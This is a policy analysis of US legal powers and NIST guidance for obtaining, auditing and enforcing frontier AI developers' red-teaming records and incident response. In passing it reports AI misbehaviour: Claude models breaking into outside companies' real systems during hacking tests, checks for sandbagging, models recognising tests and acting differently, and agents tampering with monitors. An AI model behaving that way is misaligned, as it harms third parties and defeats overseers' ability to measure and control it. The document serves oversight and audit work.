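The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue subpoenas, but it could not use them to obtain transcripts, logs or a model from a developer, even if the model had dangerous hacking skills. Congress created the power for cases in which the agency finds a vulnerable device connected to the internet, such as a control unit at a water plant, and cannot tell who owns it. CISA can then make an internet provider hand over basic subscriber details, such as a name and address, so that the agency can warn the customer.

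Incident reporting is slightly more useful. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule, which it had postponed until at least May 2026. If CISA suspects that a covered company has failed to report, it can request information and follow up with a subpoena.

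The duty to report falls on the company that suffers the incident. If a developer's model broke into a hospital's network during testing, as models from three developers did to other companies in 2026, the hospital might have to report the break-in, but the law would not clearly require the developer to report what its model had done. The developer might well have to report if thieves got into its own network and copied the weights. The duty does not apply in the example, where the model is dangerous but nobody has yet broken into anything.

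### Congressional subpoenas

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony from private companies. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court has long treated it as part of the power to make laws. A subpoena must serve a legitimate legislative purpose and concern a subject within the committee's jurisdiction. Both would be easy to show for frontier AI, since Congress is considering several bills on the subject.

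Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, and that the party and outside groups expect its investigations to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It is less clear who would run such an inquiry. The incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety also plans to look into the causes of AI incidents, but caucuses are informal groups that cannot issue subpoenas.

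A congressional committee could demand both the transcripts and the internal logs without connecting them to defense, consumers or exports, but it would have difficulty enforcing the demand. Committees usually threaten prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in jail. But the Justice Department, which answers to a Republican president, decides whether to prosecute, so a developer on good terms with the White House might risk refusing. A federal statute allows the Senate to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties instead. The House can also sue, but it has no similar statute to rely on.

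A subpoena is a poor way to get access to a model for testing. Committees use subpoenas to obtain papers and witnesses, and there is no established procedure for making a company connect its product to a government laboratory. They could ask GAO to test the public version, as GAO did in the spring of 2026, but that version would have its safeguards on.

Committees can also obtain what BIS already holds. Under ECRA, export control information must go to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. In November 2026, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public licensing records on nearly 880,000 advanced chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers. Releasing licensing records helps oversight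 of export decisions, but releasing red-team transcripts that contain usable instructions for a weapon would be alarming.

### The three demands compared

The table gives the likely result of each demand. Most of these uses are untested in court, and "probably" means that the wording of the law supports the demand.

| Power | Raw red-team transcripts | Logs of internal use | Access for government tests |
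|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 (BIS) | Probably, as part of a defense-industry study | Probably, if the request is limited | Doubtful |
| FTC section 6(b) order | A written account, and perhaps the transcripts | A written account, and perhaps the logs | No |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes, if they bear on a suspected violation | Only where relevant to that violation | Doubtful |
| ECRA investigation (BIS) | Perhaps, if they bear on a licence or violation | Yes, for a model under export controls | Arguable for a controlled model |
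| CISA subpoena and incident rules | No | Only details of a reportable incident | No |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes, though enforcement may be slow | Yes, though enforcement may be slow | No established way |

An agency that obtained the transcripts would still need outside experts to tell whether the model's advice on a virus would work. ECRA allows BIS to share licensing and enforcement information case by case with agencies that do not enforce export controls, which could include CAISI or a national laboratory. The DPA protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, so BIS would want a clear legal basis before sharing it. The FTC is more restricted because it can share investigative material mainly with other law enforcement agencies, and CAISI is not one. An official choosing between these powers should therefore decide who will read the records before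 demanding them.

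## Auditing a developer's own red-teaming

No federal agency has a duty to audit a developer's red-teaming. EO 14409 provides for officials to run their own tests of a model but not for them to check the developer's tests, and CAISI examines only what developers agree to show it. Some states have begun to write audit duties into law, but only for companies. If federal officials did obtain a developer's raw red-teaming transcripts, and the developer said its red-teamers could not get its model to help with a biological weapon, someone would have to work out whether the red-teaming supports that claim.

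### What an auditor would ask

An auditor would start with the dangers the developer chose to test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Most developers' reports are narrower. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, so an auditor worried about criminal hacking would need other records. Testing for a single danger can also have gaps. A red team might ask the model only for facts found in any biology textbook and never ask it to work out why an experiment failed, which is where a beginner would need the most help.

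Failed attacks are good evidence of a model's safety only if the attackers were competent and tried hard. If a log contains 5,000 independent attempts and no successes, an auditor can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 0.06% of the time (three divided by the number of attempts). But if the log consists of 50 prompts, each sent 100 times, there may in effect be only 50 attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 6%. Neither figure applies to attackers more skilled than the testers.

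The auditor would check the testers' skill and persistence, and how long they had. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends testing long conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Developers sometimes admit that they did too little elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI blogger thezvi describes a test of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically. Poor elicitation undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result.

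The auditor also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during the tests. If testers fail to get dangerous help from the public product, the underlying model may still be able to provide it, which matters if someone steals the weights or finds a new jailbreak. Failures with the safeguards off are more reassuring because they suggest that the model can provide little dangerous help.

An auditor should check the test environment as well as the results, because testing without safeguards has its own risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

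A developer's tests may include versions of the model other than the one it released. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. According to thezvi, the sample included transcripts from both the final version and partly trained ones. Including earlier versions helps show whether a problem appeared during training, but an auditor would want to know how many of the 1,000 transcripts came from the version customers now use. Even if all of them did, a sample of that size has about a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 1,000.

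The product can also change after release, for example when the developer adjusts a filter. An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

A harder problem is that the model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, not always for the better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model might hide what it can do. An auditor can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning,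 but a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it, so it is worth repeating some tests in more realistic settings and comparing the results with logs of real use. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

The developer's report may also omit a worrying result. The auditor would ask who chose the tests, who could stop one early, and who could edit or block an outside tester's findings. Some of the answers will be in contracts, but private interviews with the red-teamers are probably more useful, because the auditor can ask each of them which result worried them most and then check whether the report includes it.

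Finally, the auditor should compare the published summary with the raw record in both directions, as financial auditors do. Tracing a figure in the summary back to the transcripts can expose an invented or miscounted result. To find an omitted result, the auditor has to start from the transcripts and check whether the summary reflects them.

The auditor should also choose the sample from the complete record, because a developer can miss things in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as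 serious. This is a fairly good argument for outside audits, since preparing for one uncovered an incident before the auditors had read anything.

The table shows how far public documents would take an auditor. What they contain varies between developers.

| What the auditor wants to know | What public documents may show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers the developer tested | A list of topics | The test plan and an expert in each danger |
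| How hard the testers tried | The number of attempts | Transcripts, details of the testers, and the model, to repeat some attacks |
| Whether safeguards were on | Often a general statement | Test settings, and the model with and without safeguards |
| Which version the developer tested | The model's name | Version records and a log of later changes |
| Whether the model recognised the test | An overall rate, at best | Transcripts with the model's reasoning, and the model, for more realistic tests |
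| Who could suppress a result | Very little | Contracts, draft reports and private interviews with staff |
| Whether the summary matches the record | The summary | The complete raw record |

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments don't meet this definition because they rely on public information and products. Developers that give more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

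The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can justify. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and depends heavily on what the company provides. AAL-1 is the highest level that audits reach today, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. An AAL-2 audit has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

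AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take even less on trust, and neither is feasible yet. At AAL-4, checks would be continuous, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The level matters a great deal to an official deciding whether to act. An AAL-1 finding that the model gives no useful help with a biological weapon depends on the company's information being accurate and complete. Such a finding may be enough when the company has a good record and the danger is moderate, but it is much weaker support for leaving a model on the market when officials already suspect the company of hiding something.

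Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. This is because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to audits of misalignment, where an auditor may have no established standard to measure against. It is weaker for the biological example, because experts can judge whether a piece of advice would work.

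### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is among the closest things to such an audit so far. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In that section of its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

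METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

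A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities will become less reassuring with each stronger model. METR also assessed Anthropic's account of its red-teaming without reading the transcripts behind it, so it could judge the argument but not whether the account was complete. The review was therefore not an audit of the red-teaming, and it probably belongs at AAL-1 or below on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

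Earlier reviewers had more access in some respects. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials, gave written answers and let METR interview key employees. For a March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Access has varied from one review to the next, as one would expect when the company decides how much to give.

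Even a review with limited access can have an effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

The deepest access came in a separate project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR examined internal test scores, staff surveys and other company data over about 11 weeks, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also reviewed the August risk report in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from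 the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help other developers move faster, is plausible. METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but a reader who doubts the conclusion cannot test it. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

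A federal auditor could avoid part of this problem by giving officials the complete report and the public a redacted one. Khan (2026) similarly suggests in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that developers file an unredacted copy of their public report with a regulator. Khan points out that the annual audits OpenAI proposed for a federal law would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified.

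### Choosing an auditor

The government could send its own examiners, rely on private auditors whom the developer pays, or use federally funded research centers, which work mainly for a federal sponsor under long-term contracts. Donors fund METR, so it belongs to none of these groups, but its experience is useful for judging all three.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Six METR staff are to have this access. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argues that the evaluators can't do what a bank supervisor does, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One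 co-author of its study of Anthropic's research received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's updated policy would require that person to withdraw from the project.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. An auditor paid by the developer could lose its fee as well as its access. To reduce that pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. These measures would help, but the auditor would still depend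 on its customers for business. Brundage and colleagues also want research into other ways of paying auditors.

Government examiners don't depend on the developer for funding, and the law could give them a right of entry that the developer cannot withdraw. But they are not independent of the White House, which matters if the president has political reasons to favour or punish a company. Research centers are in a similar position because they depend on the agency that sponsors them.

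Private auditors are probably more skilled than the government for now. They have worked with the developers' newest models and can apply one method to several companies, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Khan notes that the government has expertise in weapons and cybersecurity but lacks the model access, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. The research centers that the Federation of American Scientists suggests, such as MITRE's security center and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, have experience in AI and cybersecurity. For a claim about biological weapons, the Energy Department's national laboratories would be a better choice, and most of them are federally funded research centers too.

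The government and the research centers have an advantage as auditors because they have staff with security clearances. An auditor without clearance could check that the developer ran 5,000 tests but could not compare the model's answers with classified information about building weapons. The research centers also have secure facilities where they could examine a model without exposing its weights.

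Speed is harder to predict. Embedded auditors could start at once because they already have access, but a small team would soon fall behind. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Khan thinks a government-run system could be faster than building a private auditing industry from nothing, because it would have only about five frontier developers to cover. Such a system would need a much larger staff than CAISSI can afford on its current budget. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that research centers would add time and cost to the government's process, but considers this manageable because the centers already hold Defense Department contracts.

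A government examiner and scientists from a national laboratory would probably be the best team to audit the biological claim. The examiner would obtain the records, and the scientists would judge them and repeat some of the attacks. A private auditor would be more useful for regular checks of how a company manages its testing, where secret knowledge matters less. Under present law, none of the three could demand access to the model, so they would probably need the developer's consent to repeat the attacks.

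## Using NIST's guidance to judge danger and mitigation

Officials who have audited a developer's red-teaming still have to decide how dangerous the model is and whether the developer has done enough to reduce the danger. No federal rule sets a standard for either judgment, so officials would probably use guidance from NIST.

NIST's best-known guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is too general to determine whether a particular model is dangerous or its risks have been adequately mitigated. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) describe it as a way to manage AI's risks to individuals, organizations and society. Its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) cover assigning responsibility for risks, identifying them, assessing them and dealing with them. A company could do all of this well and still tolerate a high risk from biological weapons. NIST added a supplement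 on generative AI in July 2024, but the framework was still at version 1.0 in April 2026, according to AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026).

### NIST AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is much closer to what the officials need. CAISI wrote it when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It covers deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, for example to build weapons, attack computer systems or make sexual images of children, but not accidents.

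NIST appears not to have finalized the guidance. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024) still treated the second draft as the latest version in a March 2026 update. The second draft cites EO 14110 as part of its basis, but President Trump revoked that order five days after the draft came out. Officials can still use the draft as technical advice, but they could not present it as settled federal policy.

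NIST gives developers seven objectives:

1. Work out, before building a model, who might misuse it and how much harm they could do.
2. Plan the safeguards that each expected capability will need, and the time and money they will take.
3. Protect the weights from thieves and disloyal staff, if theft would be dangerous.
4. Measure the model's dangerous capabilities and try to defeat its safeguards.
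5. Decide whether and how to release the model in light of the results.
6. Watch for misuse after release, and respond to it.
7. Publish an account of how the company manages these risks.

For each objective, NIST suggests practices and the records that would show whether the company followed them. For a red-team exercise, the records include the goal, the team's expertise, and the time and access it had. An auditor could use these lists almost unchanged as a document request.

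### Marginal risk

NIST wants developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other AI models. If a model merely repeats a dangerous recipe that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is low.

The draft's appendix on cyberattacks gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20% of a criminal group's time on each attack. The group can then carry out five attacks in the time that four used to take, an increase of 25%. If attacks of that kind already cost their victims $1 billion a year, the marginal risk would be about $250 million a year. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more criminals.

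Measuring only the risk a model adds to that of available tools is a sensible way to avoid blaming it for dangers that already existed. But NIST counts existing AI models among those tools, so the baseline rises with every release. Five developers could each release a model slightly more helpful to a terrorist than the last, and each could truthfully report a small marginal risk. An official could avoid this problem by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date.

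### Judging the biological claim

In the example from earlier sections, a developer says its red-teamers could not get its model to help with a biological weapon. The draft's chemical and biological appendix would help officials test that claim.

Auditors would begin by considering who might misuse the model. NIST suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organized violent group with some money, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Each faces technical barriers, such as not knowing why an experiment failed, and operational ones, such as getting equipment. They also face motivational barriers, since people may give up on a plan that looks too hard. A model could help a beginner a great deal with the technical barriers but hardly help a trained virologist with them.

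The officials would then look at the kind of test the developer ran. Automated question sets are cheap to run and cover many topics, but the best models already match human experts on many of the easier tasks, so a high score is hard to interpret. Experts can judge whether the model's answers would work in practice. Uplift studies measure the model's effect more directly by giving it to one group, giving another group only ordinary tools, and comparing how well they do. Some are done in a laboratory, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. NIST recommends paying particular attention to the best performers, because a few people may gain a lot even when the average gain is modest.

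By this standard, a log of 5,000 failed prompts would not be enough. If test results conflict, NIST advises developers to be cautious, especially to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

NIST also says that companies that cannot afford laboratory studies can compare their new model with one that others have studied well. In its example, an older model gave real help with making a virus, and a developer might conclude that its own model's risk is manageable because it scores much lower on questions about laboratory problems. This example is less convincing than the general idea, because a model can be less helpful than a dangerous one and still be too helpful. The comparison would be better evidence if the older model had given little help.

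### What NIST asks before release

A developer following the draft would test its model during training, after training, and again in the finished product. It could start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the results were worrying or unclear. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model and allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do.

NIST recommends choosing red-teamers for their expertise and independence, and giving them at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team is still weaker than real attackers, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier, for instance by splitting a hard problem into parts.

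The draft groups safeguards by how they work:

- Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Filters and human reviewers can detect misuse, and the company can block the users responsible.
- The company can limit who gets the model or its riskiest features.
- A staged release gives the model to a small group first and to the public later.
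- Work with other businesses can make an attack harder to carry out, for example by improving the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- If nothing else is enough, the developer can delay building the model.

NIST says these measures vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. According to the biological appendix, checking a user's identity and monitoring use may be enough for literature reviews and similar work. Detailed laboratory help may also call for proof that the user belongs to a research institution. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to spread a pathogen over a city, so NIST suggests severely restricting such help.

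Hacking is harder to deal with because someone who asks a model to find flaws in software could be planning to fix them or to exploit them. The cyber appendix therefore puts more weight on monitoring accounts over time and on giving defenders early access, which is the idea behind the trusted partners in EO 14409. NIST cautions that early access helps only if defenders then repair their systems, and many are slow to do so or run old software that nobody can repair.

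Once the safeguards are in place, the developer estimates the remaining risk. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should decide whether to change or delay the release. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep finding new ways to use the model. But the developer measures the risk against its own tolerance, and the draft gives no figure for how much risk is too much.

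Suppose an uplift study finds that 10 of 100 beginners finish a laboratory task without the model and 15 finish with it. One company could cancel a release because of this result, another could go ahead, and both could say they had followed the draft. An official who thought the second company was wrong could use NIST's methods to explain the danger but could not point to a limit the company had broken.

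### What NIST asks after misuse

After release, developers should watch for misuse and have designated people ready to respond. They can strengthen safeguards, cut off users, return to an earlier version or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The last two options are barely available for an open model, so NIST suggests a trial period in which the public can use the model only through the company's service.

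The draft also recommends rewarding people who report flaws and promising not to sue researchers who look for them in good faith. It recommends that developers share verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases, but does not specify how soon.

### What commenters wanted

The main dispute over the drafts concerned thresholds. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their 2024 comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued that companies should not decide whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a set maximum. They wanted NIST to also allow capability thresholds, which tie required safeguards to what a model can do. This seems right for now, because testers can find out whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, but nobody can reliably estimate the yearly probability that a terrorist will use it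 successfully.

Schuett and colleagues also asked for checks on whether the tests are valid, and for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They thought it unclear which models the guidance covered, since they estimated that at least 180 released models were large enough to meet the size part of the definition. They suggested naming models that almost certainly qualify, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations.

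NIST accepted some of this. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the second added the biological and cyber appendices, an appendix on measurement methods, and more material on marginal risk and open models. The second draft asks developers to explain how each test relates to real misuse and to record why they thought a release was safe enough, which is a fairly close substitute for a safety case. But it sets no capability thresholds and keeps the broad definition. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, was more satisfied and reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

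Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to have companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. The change would take little effort and would make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the risk was acceptable. The group also wanted a companion document on misaligned models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked for more use of independent experts. It supported monitoring for misuse but wanted methods that do not let developers read users' conversations indiscriminately. The second draft is apparently the latest, so NIST has not answered these comments in a new version.

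### The October 2026 key practices

NIST has since covered part of the missing subject. On 16 October 2026 it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, written jointly with NSA and CISA, which concerns AI agents that do things nobody told them to do. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents with little human supervision.

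The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and thereby breaks the limits on its task or the controls that keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. An agent could therefore cause a control incident by making an unauthorized payment, without hacking anything.

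If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not consider the event primarily a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The distinction is useful for working out what went wrong, but a company may not know for days whether an outsider was involved. Until it knows, it would be safer to respond the same way in either case.

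The definition could also be hard to apply to the four break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests. Testers had told the models to hack but had not meant for them to attack real companies. These events would probably count as control incidents because the tests had an intended boundary, but a developer could argue that its agent had followed instructions.

The ten practices follow the order of an incident. Developers should (1) limit what agents can reach, (2) train staff to respond, (3) monitor the agents and (4) prevent the agents from tampering with the monitors. When something goes wrong, developers should (5) preserve the evidence, (6) stop the activity and (7) repair the controls before restarting. They should then inform (8) the people affected, (9) the government and (10) the public.

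The agencies want developers to build a way to shut down agents quickly before they need it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the triggers for a shutdown include unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working. According to The National Law Review, developers should automatically halt the affected agents, pause similar ones, and cancel any passwords or other credentials the agents obtained.

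Before resuming work, a developer should rebuild the system from copies it knows are sound and check that the monitors and the shutdown mechanism work. It can also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the developer should avoid rewarding the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk before work restarts, but no government official has to agree.

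Developers should first meet any legal duty to report to the government, such as a duty to report a cyber incident to CISA. They should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses, including why the agent acted as it did. Reporting only that an agent entered a hospital's network would be much less useful than explaining how it got out of the test.

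Recent delays suggest that developers need deadlines. The TechRadar article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. It also reports that four developers disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October 2026, about half of which affected outsiders. The article's own tally, which adds other documented cases, is probably over 80. The article also criticizes the practices for neglecting victims. Developers are supposed to notify victims, but the guidance does little to help a hospital or government office detect an intruding agent itself.

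NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, and NIST now plans to update its main guide to responding to cyber incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

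### What an agency would need to enforce the guidance

The table combines both documents and shows where an official would need a power from somewhere else.

| What the guidance recommends | What it leaves to the developer | What an agency would need to enforce it | Whether that power exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds:** release a model only if the remaining risk is tolerable | How much risk is tolerable, and whether to decide before testing | A legal limit, and a ban on releasing models that exceed it | No general power, though export controls can reach some models |
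| **Deadlines:** tell victims and the government about incidents | How soon to tell them, and whether to make voluntary reports at all | A duty to report within a fixed time | Only for some incidents, such as the serious cyber incidents covered by CISA's planned rule |
| **Outside verification:** use independent red-teamers and auditors | Whom to choose, and what they may see | A right to examine the records and the model | Often for records, but doubtful for the model |
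| **Resuming work:** restart agents only after checks and approval by senior leaders | Whether the checks were good enough | A power to halt the work and approve a restart | No general power |
| **Refusal to comply:** no penalty, because the guidance is voluntary | Whether to follow any of it | A penalty, or an order that a court will enforce | Not for ignoring guidance alone |

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

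An agency can adopt NIST guidance in a regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject. Federal rules require the agency to identify a particular edition, so companies would not automatically have to follow NIST's later changes. This protects companies from unexpected new requirements, but AI tests go out of date within months, so the regulation could soon require outdated ones. No agency has clear authority to adopt AI 800-1 as a general rule for developers.

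A contract is easier, because the government can set conditions when it buys something. The Defense Department did this with cybersecurity. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a set of recommendations for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The department wrote them into a standard contract clause and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government.

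For years contractors mostly graded themselves, on a scale from −203 to 110. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The Defense Department has since begun to phase in certification, which requires outside assessors for many contracts.

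The government could do the same with frontier models, and it has some leverage because large developers want its business. Participants in NIST's May workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But SP 800-171 had 110 requirements that an assessor could score one by one, whereas much of AI 800-1 advises developers to "consider" something. Officials would first have to turn that advice into specific duties. A developer could also avoid the terms by declining the contract.

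A settlement can bind a company that an agency has already accused of breaking the law. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission settled an investigation into data breaches at the phone company TracFone. TracFone agreed to pay $16 million and adopt a security programme in line with widely accepted standards, such as NIST's. An agency could ask an AI developer for similar terms, but it would first need a plausible case against the developer.

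States can reward companies for following NIST's guidance without requiring it. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to NIST's cybersecurity framework or another recognized standard. A 2025 Texas AI law offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. But a company that expects no lawsuits can ignore these incentives.

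Finally, a court can use guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although the practices are expressly not legal guidance. They cite no case in which this has happened, but the prediction fits negligence law. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. Similarly, an AI developer could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless, and a victim could cite the October practices to show that the precautions were well known.

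Such evidence would not settle a case by itself. A developer could reply that AI 800-1 is an unfinished draft and that NIST says its practices may not suit every situation. A developer that had followed the guidance could also cite it in its own defence. Most such cases would reach court only after someone had suffered harm, so they would do little to help an official stop an imminent dangerous release.

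## Ordering a model withdrawn under export control law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to take AI models off the market, which NIST's guidance gives nobody the power to do. The department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

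### From release to shutdown

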